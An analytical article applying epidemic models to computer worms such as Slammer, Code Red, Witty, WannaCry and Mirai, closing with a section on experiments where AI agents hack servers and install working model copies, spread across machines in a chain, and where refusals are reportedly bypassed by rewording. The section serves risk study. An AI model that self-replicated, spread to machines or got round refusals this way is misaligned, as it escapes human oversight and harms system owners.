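The right-hand side is positive whenever I is between 0 and 1, so the infected share keeps rising towards 1. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, solves the equation by following the ratio of infected to susceptible hosts, I/S. The infected share grows at the relative rate βS and the susceptible share shrinks at the relative rate βI. Their ratio therefore grows at the rate βS + βI, which is simply β, because S + I = 1. If i is the infected share at the start,

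I/S = i/(1 − i) × e^(βt)

Replacing S with 1 − I and solving for I gives the logistic curve:

I = i × e^(βt) / (1 − i + i × e^(βt))

The ratio I/S doubles every 0.693/β days throughout the outbreak, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With β at 0.5 per day, the doubling time is 1.4 days. Each doubling of the ratio doubles the number of infected hosts while few are infected, and halves the number of susceptible hosts when almost all are infected. The uninfected share therefore shrinks exponentially towards zero. After half the hosts have been infected, the share still uninfected falls to a third, a fifth, a ninth and a seventeenth over the next four doubling times.

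### From one infected host to 75,000

Moore and colleagues report that the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines and that its spread at first followed a logistic curve. Suppose that 75,000 hosts mix evenly and one is infected. The ratio of infected to susceptible hosts is then 1 to 74,999, and it must double 16.2 times before half the hosts are infected. Another 6.6 doublings bring the infected share to 99 per cent. Because the curve is symmetrical, the infection takes as long to spread from half the hosts to all but one as it does to spread from one host to half.

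The equation never quite reaches 100 per cent, but a real population consists of whole hosts, and the last of them catches the infection after a finite time. *Interacting particle systems as stochastic social dynamics* (2013) analyses the version of the model that includes chance. When k out of n hosts are infected, the average wait for the next infection is

(n − 1)/(k(n − k)) × 1/β

The wait between infections is longest at the start and end of the outbreak. The first infected host takes 1/β on average to infect another, and the last susceptible host stays uninfected for just as long after all the others are infected. The waits add up to an average of about 2(ln n + 0.58)/β before everyone is infected.

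| Stage reached among 75,000 hosts | Doubling times in the equation | Average doubling times with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half infected | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| 99% infected | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| One host left uninfected | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| Every host infected | never | 34.1 |

Chance typically shifts the halfway point by about two doubling times in either direction, mostly because the first few infections may come early or late, but it doesn't change the outcome. In an SIR outbreak with R0 = 2, about 15,200 of the 75,000 hosts would never be infected.

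Uneven contact doesn't spare anyone in the SI model either. Mei, Mohagheghi and colleagues proved in *On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks* (2017) that the infection eventually reaches every host in a network, however weak the links, as long as a path of links leads from each host to every other. The model has no threshold like R0 = 1, below which an outbreak fails. Late in the outbreak, a host's chance of still being uninfected falls at a rate proportional to the combined strength of its links. The chance takes ten times as long to halve for a host with one link as for a host with ten links of the same strength.

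### Why finite infectiousness lets some hosts escape

The SIR and SI models have the same equation for susceptible hosts, dS/dt = −βSI. In both, a host that starts out susceptible escapes with probability

e^(−total force of infection)

In the SIR model, the force of infection added up over the whole epidemic can't exceed R0, because each infected host contributes a finite amount before it recovers. In the SI model, hosts never recover, so the infected fraction I approaches 1 and the force of infection approaches β. The total then grows without limit, and the chance of escaping infection falls to zero.

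Outbreaks also use up susceptible hosts in the SI model. When 99 per cent of hosts are infected, 99 out of 100 contacts are with hosts that already have the infection. But infected hosts keep making contacts until the rest are infected, whereas in the SIR model most of them would be removed first. Depletion therefore slows an outbreak but doesn't stop it unless infected hosts are also removed.

A few persistent cases can be enough for an outbreak to reach everyone. Suppose β is 0.5 per day and 99 per cent of infected hosts recover with immunity after four days on average, while 1 per cent transmit for ever. The outbreak at first looks like an ordinary one with R0 = 2 and leaves about a fifth of hosts uninfected. But by then 0.8 per cent of the population are persistent transmitters. They keep infecting others, who start short chains of infection, and the uninfected share halves every three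 to five months. This is why Ma and Earn's version of the final-size relation requires the average infectious period to be finite.

A host can stay infectious forever and still transmit a finite amount. If its infectiousness halves every month, all its future transmission adds up to only 1.44 months at the original rate. Diekmann and colleagues therefore assume that the function A(τ), which describes how infectious a host is τ days after infection, has a finite area under its graph, but not that it ever reaches zero.

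In a closed, evenly mixed population, hosts can escape an unopposed outbreak only if infected hosts eventually stop transmitting, but that isn't always enough. An infection that always kills still reaches everyone if the survivors' contact rate stays constant as others die, because the force of infection on the last living hosts, added up over time, is infinite. If contacts become less frequent as hosts die, death protects the others only by ending transmission, just as recovery with immunity does.

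### When hosts can catch the infection again

Recovery ends transmission only temporarily if it leaves no immunity. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) gives influenza as an example of an infection without long-lasting immunity. A computer that someone cleans but doesn't patch is in a similar position, since the same worm can infect it again. In the SIS model, hosts return to the susceptible group as soon as they recover:

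dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

The infected share stops changing when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by I gives β(1 − I) = γ, and therefore

I = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0

Mei and colleagues show that if R0 is above one, the infected share settles at this level from any starting point above zero. This level equals the herd immunity threshold, at which a share 1/R0 of hosts is susceptible. An SIR outbreak passes through this point and then dies out, but in the SIS model recovered hosts become susceptible again and replace those newly infected, so the number of infected hosts holds steady.

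With R0 = 2, half of all hosts are uninfected at any moment, but which hosts those are changes from week to week. If β is 0.5 per day and infections last four days on average, a susceptible host faces a force of infection of 0.25 per day, so it also waits four days on average for its next infection. A host that has never been infected has a chance of e^(−7.5), or about one in 1,800, of remaining uninfected for another 30 days. The share of hosts never infected therefore shrinks exponentially in the SIS model too.

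In a finite population the infection eventually dies out by chance, but usually far too late to spare any hosts. Kessler (2007), in *Epidemic Size in the SIS Model of Endemic Infections*, found that the average number of infections before extinction grows exponentially with population size when R0 is above one. For 100 hosts, a single initial case and R0 = 2, his approximation gives about 3 billion infections, or 30 million per host. That average includes the introductions that fail at once. For 100 hosts and an R0 of only 1.1, his exact formula gives about 30 infections, so many hosts would never catch the infection.

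Infections with fading immunity fall between the SIR and SIS models. The simulations in *PNet* (2023) settle at constant numbers of infected and temporarily immune hosts. In the equations, the susceptible share is again 1/R0, and the remaining hosts are either infected or immune. If infection lasts four days, immunity lasts a year and R0 is 2, only about 0.5 per cent of hosts are infected at any time. A host that has never caught the infection would then take about a year on average to catch it, compared with four days if there were no immunity, but it is still likely to catch it eventually.

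Births, by contrast, keep adding hosts that the infection hasn't yet reached. Suppose a persistent infection harms nobody, hosts die at a rate μ (mu), and uninfected newborns replace them. The equation for I is then the SIS equation with μ in place of γ, so a share μ/β of hosts is uninfected at any time. If each infected person makes one infectious contact every two years and people live for 70 years on average, R0 is 35 and about 3 per cent of people are uninfected.

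Even though the infection is lifelong, the same share of people escape it because they die before catching it. The exact figure depends on the risk of death being the same at every age, an assumption Diekmann and colleagues call "way off" for modern human societies.

The following table compares the three models in a large, closed population, for outbreaks that take off.

| Model | Infected in the long run, R0 = 2 | Ever infected, R0 = 2 | Infected in the long run, R0 = 10 | Ever infected, R0 = 10 |
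|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR (lasting immunity or death) | 0% | 79.7% | 0% | 99.995% |
| SIS (no immunity) | 50% | approaches 100% | 90% | approaches 100% |
| SI (no removal) | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

(R0 is infinite in the SI model, so its row shows what would happen if infected hosts transmitted at the same rate β as in the other models but never stopped.)

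### Viruses that last a lifetime

Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever and stays in the body for life, infects nearly everyone. Kuri, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology of Epstein-Barr virus infection and infectious mononucleosis in the United Kingdom*, estimate that about 95 per cent of healthy people are infected. In *Age-specific Epstein-Barr virus seroprevalence in Costa Rica*, a study of 2,990 people, more than 80 per cent of adolescents and more than 90 per cent of adults had antibodies. Among 17,794 patients tested at a French hospital, nearly all those over 25 had antibodies, according to *Evolution of Epstein–Barr Virus Infection Seroprevalence in a French University Hospital*. Hospital patients are not a random sample, but all three results fit an infection that continues to infect previously uninfected people as they age.

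The infected share of a population approaches 100 per cent more slowly than it would if the risk of infection were constant. *The Role of Epstein-Barr Virus in the Pathogenesis of Autoimmune Diseases* cites British figures in which about 30 per cent of children aged one to four had no antibodies, compared with about 4 per cent of people aged 20 to 25. If everyone had faced the same risk at every age, the figure for children implies that only about one in 10,000 of the young adults would still be uninfected. Risk probably falls after early childhood, or the children who escape early have less contact with carriers than others do. Past changes in exposure could also contribute, because the figures compare different people at one time.

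Herpes simplex infections also last for life, but they are much further from infecting everyone. In *Estimated global and regional incidence and prevalence of herpes simplex virus infections*, Harfouche, AlMukdad and colleagues (2024) estimated that 64.2 per cent of people under 50 had type 1 in 2020. Type 1 mainly causes cold sores, and people usually catch it by mouth in childhood. Type 2 spreads almost entirely through sex, and only 13.3 per cent of people aged 15 to 49 had it.

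Harfouche and colleagues obtained these figures by fitting a version of the escape formula to antibody surveys. If the force of infection is a constant λ per year, the share infected by age a is 1 − e^(−λa). They multiplied this by k, the largest share that can ever be infected, because in some data the infected share levels off below 100 per cent. They point out that the levelling off could result from fewer new infections at older ages, so a k below 1 does not necessarily mean that some people are naturally resistant.

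These viruses differ from the SI model. A carrier of herpes simplex transmits only when the virus is active. Someone who has few sexual partners, or one lifelong partner who is also uninfected, may never be exposed to type 2, so the network of contacts needn't connect everyone. Exposure also changes with age, and people die. A person's total force of infection is therefore finite, and for type 2 it is often small, even though carriers stay infected for life.

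### How long a host has to transmit

An infection doesn't have to last for ever to reach everyone. When R0 is large, about N × e^(−R0) hosts escape in the SIR model. If we measure the average infectious period in doubling times of 0.693/β, this expression becomes

N × 2^(−infectious period)

Each additional doubling time that hosts spend transmitting therefore halves the number that escape infection. The table applies this to 75,000 hosts, using the full final-size relation where the approximation is too rough.

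| Average infectious period, in doubling times | R0 | Expected number never infected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 37,500 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 5,800 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 300 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 22.2 | 0.00002 |

(The doubling time is the one the outbreak would have without removal. Actual growth is slower, especially in the first row.)

If hosts transmit for much longer than 16 doubling times, removal makes no practical difference to how many become infected. An outbreak without removal takes about that long to infect half the population. This time grows only with the logarithm of the number of hosts, so it is about 26 doubling times for a population a thousand times larger.

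The SIR and SI models still predict different outcomes afterwards. Faris notes that the infected share goes to 1 without removal, but eventually returns to zero if there is any removal at all. He concludes that the SI model captures only the onset of an SIR outbreak, well before the peak. His conclusion is too strict when R0 is very large. With R0 = 100, 94 per cent of hosts are infected at once at the SIR model's peak, and until then its curve stays close to the logistic one.

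Suppose a worm's doubling time is one minute and owners take an hour on average to clean and patch an infected machine. Each machine then transmits for an average of 60 doubling times. Cleaning eventually rids the network of the worm, but by then the worm has almost certainly infected every vulnerable machine it can reach.

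## Computer worms: which reached nearly every vulnerable machine and which did not

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began infecting machines shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending out more than 55 million copies a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, while the people fighting it needed up to an hour to respond.

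Slammer could infect only machines that ran certain Microsoft database software and lacked a patch. Microsoft had released the patch about six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. One reason was that the patch caused problems on some systems, and Microsoft issued further versions and then withdrew them, according to Kristoff's *Remembering SQL Slammer*, a retrospective written twenty years later for the network security company Netscout.

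The worm infected about 75,000 machines on an Internet with about 4.3 billion (2^32) possible addresses. Machines that had the patch or didn't run the software are like people who are immune before an outbreak starts.

Slammer spread by random scanning, in which each infected machine sent copies to random addresses, whether or not a vulnerable machine was there. This comes close to the even mixing that the SI model assumes, and the worm's early growth followed the logistic curve. Growth then slowed because the copies filled the available network capacity and some networks failed under the load.

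Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. According to Moore and colleagues, this relieved the networks but came too late to limit the spread. Cleanup eventually succeeded. Twenty years later, Kristoff's team monitored about 300 systems around the Internet for several weeks and received no copies of the worm.

### How well the 90 per cent is known

Nobody had a list of vulnerable machines to compare with the number infected. Moore and colleagues instead monitored large blocks of mostly unused addresses, where almost any incoming message is suspicious, and used the scans that arrived there to estimate the worm's scanning rate across the whole Internet. They calculated that at 55 million scans a second, the worm would cover more than 90 per cent of all addresses in a little over ten minutes. If vulnerable machines were as likely to be scanned as other addresses, the worm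 would have reached the same share of them.

The figure looks conservative. At that rate, random scans reach any given address every 78 seconds on average, or 7.7 times in ten minutes. This is the total force of infection on a vulnerable machine, so the machine's chance of escaping is e^(−7.7), or about one in 2,200. Only about 35 of 75,000 machines would remain uninfected. The true number uninfected was probably higher, because congestion kept scans from reaching some networks.

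Flaws in the worm's random number generator made its spread harder to measure. Each copy cycled through a list much shorter than the full set of Internet addresses, so many copies never contacted the monitored blocks. Moore and colleagues therefore couldn't count infected machines directly during the first minutes. In the first half hour they recorded 74,856 different addresses of infected machines, which they treat as a lower bound on the number infected. The flaws probably protected few machines, because the copies used different lists that together covered the Internet about evenly.

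The estimate also applies only to machines the worm could reach. Kristoff notes that a few networks were already blocking this kind of traffic before the outbreak, so an unpatched machine on one of those networks could escape infection no matter how long the worm kept scanning.

### How fast cleanup would have had to be

The number of machines that one infected machine can infect per second, if all the others are still uninfected, is its scan rate multiplied by the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine sent about 4,000 scans a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, this gives

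β = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second

The doubling time is 0.693/β, or about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. A doubling time of exactly 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable machines. That is plausible, since Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, put the number that Slammer infected at between 75,000 and 100,000. (Moore and colleagues also give a rate of seven infections per machine per minute. In the logistic equation, this would mean a doubling time of six seconds and about 125,000 vulnerable machines, so their two figures don't quite agree.)

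If owners took an hour on average to clean and patch an infected machine, R0 would be 0.07 × 3,600, or about 250. Congestion reduced the scan rate to about 730 per machine per second once most vulnerable machines were infected, but R0 would still be about 46 at that rate. The expected number of machines that escape, 75,000 × e^(−46), is effectively zero.

At the early scan rate, owners would have had to clean and patch infected machines within 29 seconds on average to leave a fifth of the machines uninfected, and in less than about 14 seconds to prevent the outbreak altogether. For even one machine to be likely to escape, the average could not have been much above three minutes, or 15 minutes at the congested rate.

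### Code Red in July and August 2001

The earlier Code Red worm spread much more slowly than Slammer but infected more machines. Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* reports more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The worm attacked Microsoft's web server software, which many people were running without knowing it. The number of infected machines rose and fell with the working day, as office workers switched their computers on and off.

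In the curve that Moore and colleagues fitted to the outbreak, each infected machine infects 1.6 others an hour at first, so the number of infected machines doubles every 26 minutes. (The 37-minute doubling time given for Code Red in the Slammer studies is actually the average time a machine takes to infect another at this rate.) At the peak, more than 2,000 machines caught the worm each minute.

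Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC, so the July outbreak doesn't show what share of vulnerable machines it could reach. Growth was already slowing by then, but Moore and colleagues believe that the worm would have infected more machines if it had continued. It began to spread again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 addresses by midnight. New infections exceeded 20,000 an hour until 17:00 UTC and then declined. Moore and colleagues interpret this decline as the approach to saturation. It is more convincing evidence of saturation than the July slowdown because the worm was still free to spread.

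Restarting a machine removed Code Red but didn't make the machine immune. When nearly all vulnerable machines were infected, a restarted one would have been reinfected after about 37 minutes on average. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that many machines were reinfected while their owners were trying to patch them. Microsoft's site for distributing updates was also infected.

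Moore and colleagues also measured how quickly owners installed the patch. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they tested 10,000 random addresses from those infected on 19 July. Until the end of July, the patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return. The share rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm returned. By mid-August, the share ranged from 66 per cent in Britain to 13 per cent in China.

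Patching helps to explain why the August outbreak was smaller. If 32 per cent of the 359,000 machines were immune by 1 August, about 244,000 were still vulnerable, fairly close to the 275,000 that Moore and colleagues observed. But preventing an outbreak would have required far more patching. If each infected machine ran for a day, R0 was about 38 before patching, so the herd immunity threshold was 97 per cent.

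Counting addresses over longer periods can overstate the number of infected computers. Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading the worm between 2 and 16 August, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many Internet providers regularly gave their customers new addresses, so the same computer could be counted several times. The counts for a single day are less prone to this error.

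### Witty, a worm that destroyed its hosts

Witty began spreading on 19 March 2004 among machines running certain firewall products, one day after the products' maker publicly announced the flaw. It repeatedly overwrote random parts of the hard disk, which eventually made the machine unusable. Shannon and Moore found that half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours. They attribute this mainly to the disk damage, although owners were also cleaning machines and blocking the traffic.

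The damage Witty did came too late to protect other machines. Shannon and Moore estimated that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines and had reached most of the vulnerable ones after about 45 minutes. It infected 110 machines in the first ten seconds, far more than random scanning could have achieved, so its author must have prepared a list of targets or already controlled the machines.

The logistic equation reproduces the rest of the outbreak fairly well. At the peak, an infected machine sent 970 scans a second on average. With 12,000 vulnerable machines, this implies a doubling time of 4.3 minutes. Starting from 160 infected machines half a minute into the outbreak, logistic growth at this rate would reach about 95 per cent of the vulnerable machines 45 minutes later.

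Witty also shows that contacts are density-dependent for a worm that scans at random. A copy sent to a crashed machine is wasted, just like a copy sent to an infected one, and the worm doesn't redirect it to a working machine, so contacts with working machines become rarer as machines crash. The ordinary final-size relation therefore holds even if the worm destroys every machine it infects. Some machines should then escape by chance if R0 is low enough, but Witty's R0 was far too high for that.

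Some machines still escaped for another reason, a mistake in how the worm chose addresses. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found that because of this mistake, no copy could select 10 per cent of addresses, however long the worm ran. These addresses were spread fairly evenly across the Internet, so Kumar and colleagues concluded that about 10 per cent of vulnerable machines never caught the worm. If the other 90 per cent numbered 12,000, about 1,300 machines escaped.

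This corrects an earlier impression that almost no vulnerable machines had escaped. In an account by SDSC, the San Diego supercomputer centre where Shannon worked, she was still confident that Witty had "nailed just about all of them". The total is also uncertain. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, thought 12,000 was too low because the worm damaged many machines before they had sent enough traffic for outsiders to notice.

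### Infections per machine before cleanup

The three worms spread at very different speeds, but a machine infected by any of them could infect many others before it stopped transmitting. The following table gives a rough R0 for each worm and the natural logarithm of the number of vulnerable machines. The SIR model predicts that one machine will escape infection when R0 equals that logarithm.

| Worm | Vulnerable machines | Infections per machine per hour | Hours of transmission | R0 | R0 at which one machine escapes |
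|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, congested | 75,000 | 46 | 1 | 46 | 11.2 |
| Code Red, 19 July | 359,000 | 1.6 | 8 | 13 | 12.8 |
| Witty | 12,000 | 3.6 | 17 | 62 | 9.4 |

(The rates assume that all other vulnerable machines are uninfected. Slammer's hour is an assumption, since many machines probably ran for longer. Code Red's eight hours run from the midpoint of the fitted curve to midnight. Witty's figures use its average scan rate of 357 a second and a constant rate of crashes that disables half of the machines in 12 hours.)

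Slammer and Witty were far above the level at which some vulnerable machines would still escape infection by chance. Code Red was close to that level in July, which fits the finding that some vulnerable machines were still uninfected when it stopped spreading. Machines with Code Red infected others much more slowly than machines with Slammer did, but they kept doing so for long enough to make up most of the difference.

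If cleanup leaves a machine immune, as patching does, the share of machines the worm reaches depends on how many others each one infects before cleanup. Restarting a machine removes the worm but leaves the machine open to reinfection, so the SIS model applies, and nearly every machine eventually catches the worm even at an R0 as low as 2.

### Patching machines before the worm reaches them

Owners can also patch uninfected machines during the outbreak, which takes those machines out of the susceptible group without adding to the infected. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley modeled Code Red by adding to the usual equations both the countermeasures that Internet providers and users take during the outbreak and the congestion that slows the worm's spread.

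The earlier model of vaccination during an outbreak also applies to worms, with patching in place of vaccination. The worm infects susceptible machines at the rate βI, and owners patch them at the rate λI. If owners never clean infected machines and few are infected at the start, a share λ/(β + λ) of all machines escapes. When owners patch as fast as the worm infects (λ = β), half of the machines escape, even though infected machines never stop transmitting.

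Congestion alone only delays the worm, because infected machines still eventually reach the rest at a lower β. But the delay gives owners more time to patch. If congestion halves β while λ stays the same, the share of machines that escape infection rises from a half to two thirds. Congestion may also slow patching, though, since owners usually download patches over the same network.

Patching was far too slow to protect machines from Slammer. Once most vulnerable machines were infected, each remaining one received a copy every 78 seconds on average, so half of those remaining could have escaped only if owners had patched them about as quickly. According to the logistic equation, Slammer took just under three minutes to infect half of the vulnerable machines. At the patching rate that Moore and colleagues measured for Code Red in late July, owners would have protected about two of the 75,000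 machines in that time.

Patching can make a difference against a slower worm. Moore and colleagues attribute part of the gap between Code Red's actual growth and their fitted curve to owners who repaired or disconnected machines during the day. The repairs and disconnections also contributed to the slowdown on 19 July, so the slowdown alone is weak evidence that the worm was running out of machines to infect.

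### WannaCry and its kill switch

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, stopped short of reaching every vulnerable machine because a security researcher triggered its off switch. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that it infected about 230,000 systems in roughly seven hours in 2017. The worm checked whether a particular web address existed and stopped its attack if it did. The researcher discovered this and registered the address, which greatly slowed the damage. The damage continued on some machines that couldn't reach the address, for instance because of a firewall.

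Halstead and Righetti put the number of computers running older versions of Windows at about 400 million, so WannaCry reached less than 0.1 per cent of them. However, Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the outbreak, and nobody knows how many of these computers were still vulnerable.

The kill switch immediately stopped most infected machines from spreading the worm, while most potential victims were still uninfected. Those potential victims escaped because transmission stopped, not because the worm was running out of vulnerable machines. They were still vulnerable, so their safety depended on the address staying registered until they had the patch.

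WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours before its kill switch took effect. Halstead and Righetti calculate that at a constant doubling time, and with no patched machines, it would have infected all 400 million machines within about 13 more hours. They consider the damage estimates from this calculation too high. The calculation also ignores that the spread would slow as fewer uninfected machines remained. On the logistic curve, about half of the machines would be infected after 13 hours, and infecting 99 per cent would take another eight. If many machines were unpatched, the kill switch therefore mattered more than the worm's first seven hours suggest.

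More detailed models don't weaken this conclusion. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) fitted several to recorded WannaCry attacks. The best fit was an extended SIR model in which infected machines can go dormant for a while. Dormancy slows an outbreak, but it doesn't reduce the final size if the machines eventually infect as many others as they would have without it.

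NotPetya, another destructive worm of 2017, had a narrower reach because its makers aimed it at Ukraine, where a government official said it had wiped 10 per cent of all computers. According to Halstead and Righetti, it spread within networks but not between them, so most machines elsewhere had no infected neighbour and escaped. The theorem that infection eventually reaches every host in the SI model does not apply to a network divided like this.

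### Mirai and the effect of restarting

Mirai infected home routers, security cameras and similar devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traces its start to 1 August 2016. Mirai infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. In September, the number of devices infected at any one time levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

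Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could infect it again. This resembles the SIS model, in which the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0. The level at which infections settled might then reflect how often people restarted their devices. Alternatively, Mirai might have infected nearly every vulnerable device.

Its growth roughly indicates which is more likely. After the first ten minutes, the number infected rose about sixfold over the rest of the 20 hours, a growth rate of 0.09 an hour. If people restarted each device once a day on average, R0 would be about 3 and two thirds of vulnerable devices would be infected at the steady level. If they restarted each device once a week, R0 would be about 16 and the share about 94 per cent. Antonakakis and colleagues don't give restart or reinfection rates that would show which estimate is closer, and the early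 growth may not have been typical of later spread.

In either case, the steady level is the number of devices infected at one time, not the number that ever caught Mirai, which in the SIS model would approach all of them. That total can't be counted from IP addresses, because devices changed addresses too often. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 55.4 million addresses over seven months, while at most about 600,000 devices were infected at once.

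That peak came at the end of November, when a new version of Mirai began to exploit a flaw in home routers. This added vulnerable devices during the outbreak, which the final-size relation doesn't allow for. By the end of February 2017, the number infected had fallen to about 100,000. Deutsche Telekom, a German provider, had patched its customers' routers soon after the attack. At Telefónica Colombia, the network with the most infected devices, the number fell by 98.5 per cent between September and February, which suggests that some network operators took action. Such measures can lower the steady level in a way that restarts alone can't, because they prevent reinfection.

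### Conficker and the viruses of the floppy-disk era

Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, so many others were immune. Security organisations took over the web addresses that the worm's makers could have used to send it instructions, but this did not clean the infected machines. Asghari, Ciere and Van Eeten found that nearly a million were still infected six years later. When machines stay infected for years, a worm can persist even if each machine infects only one or two others a year.

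Viruses of the early 1990s spread much less widely. Most travelled on floppy disks or in programs that people copied for one another. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM studied virus incidents in a large group of business computers and found surprisingly few infected machines. Only a small share of known viruses appeared at all, partly because many had an R0 below one. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, because people mostly exchanged software with the same few colleagues.

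Kephart and White suggested that cleanup also explained the low numbers. If people who found a virus on one computer also checked the computers that had exchanged software with it, they would clean many infected machines before those machines could infect others. When a virus spread on disks that people carried between computers, a check on the same day could be soon enough to prevent the next infection. A machine infected with Slammer typically infected another within about 14 seconds, which was too fast for such checks.

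## What experiments on self-copying AI have measured

Predicting an outbreak of self-copying AI with the models in the earlier sections requires knowing how many machines are vulnerable, the rate β at which one infected machine infects others, and the average time 1/γ before someone removes a copy. Experiments have mostly measured β, or parts of it. They provide little information about how many machines outside the laboratory are vulnerable, and none measured how long removal takes.

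Copying an AI takes more steps than copying an ordinary computer worm. The AI has to gain control of a machine, transfer a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which can fill more than a hundred gigabytes) and get the model running on unfamiliar hardware. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, scored such skills separately, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but RepliBench didn't test the whole sequence together.

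### How often copying succeeds and how long it takes

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. In each run, they told an AI agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. They had left the server undefended and planted one easy weakness on it. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests on the new machine.

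| Model in control | Weights it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |

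The two models at the top, Claude and GPT, couldn't copy themselves because they are closed models, whose weights stay on their developers' servers. They installed an open model from the Chinese Qwen family instead. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well a strong model can carry out the steps, not how often a model can spread itself. The Qwen copy on the new machine would be a weaker attacker, since Qwen had a success rate of only 19 per cent when it was in control.

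Success rates rose quickly between generations of models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The newest model tested was released in March 2026, so later models would probably do better.

Refusals would slow an outbreak, but they are unreliable. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that rewording the task could get round a refusal. Anyone who has an open model's weights can also retrain it not to refuse.

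In a separate test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada and let it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next server and started another copy there without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. That is about 54 minutes per copy, nearly 400 times the doubling time of the Slammer worm.

If every copy made another every 54 minutes, one copy would become more than 10,000 within 12 hours. This projection assumes there are always more vulnerable machines to infect, so it leaves out the factor 1 − I in the SI equation. It describes early growth but can't predict the final size, because the number of copies it gives depends only on how long it runs.

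It also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If one attempt in three succeeds, as in the single-server runs of the same model, and failed attempts take just as long, 12 hours of spread would produce fewer than 50 copies. The 54 minutes come from one successful chain, so a β calculated from them is too high unless it also accounts for failures.

Later copying steps in a chain may also fail more often. When Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B from machines that earlier copies had set up, the success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first server to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. Each server had a different weakness, and the weights are the same in every generation, so the decline doesn't show that copies of copies work less well.

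### Traffic, hardware and detection

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. Sending them within an hour requires a steady 260 megabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre but more than most home connections can upload. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of sending them from the infected machine. That avoids the upload limit, but the spread then depends on a site that could block the downloads.

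In the experiment, Qwen3.5-122B ran on two data-centre graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the smaller models ran on one. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B are small enough for high-end consumer graphics chips, but that only a small fraction of servers on the Internet have suitable chips. They expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding machines that have the hardware and that current open models can break into. The experiment didn't test this search, because the instructions named the target. The number of vulnerable machines, which the worm studies estimated from Internet traffic, is therefore unknown for this kind of AI.

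Anyone monitoring a network can see large transfers and newly started AI models, but both are routine in companies that work with AI. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If AI copies went undetected for that long, each would have time to make many others. However, the figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and nobody in the experiment was looking for the copies or trying to remove them.

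### Thirty-three machines in seven days

An experiment from June 2026 comes closer to an epidemic, because it followed an AI-driven worm through a whole network. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. The worm used an open model to work out an attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time releasing the worm from a single machine and letting it run for seven days.

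On average, the worm installed itself on 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains of infection had seven generations, but only two runs got that far, and the average was about five.

Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine. No security software was running, and nobody cleaned infected machines. These are almost the conditions of the SI model, in which the infection eventually reaches all hosts. The losses at each stage explain why the worm had not reached every machine after a week.

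| Stage | Machines, average per run | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the network | 33 | |
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 1.7 |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 8.2 |
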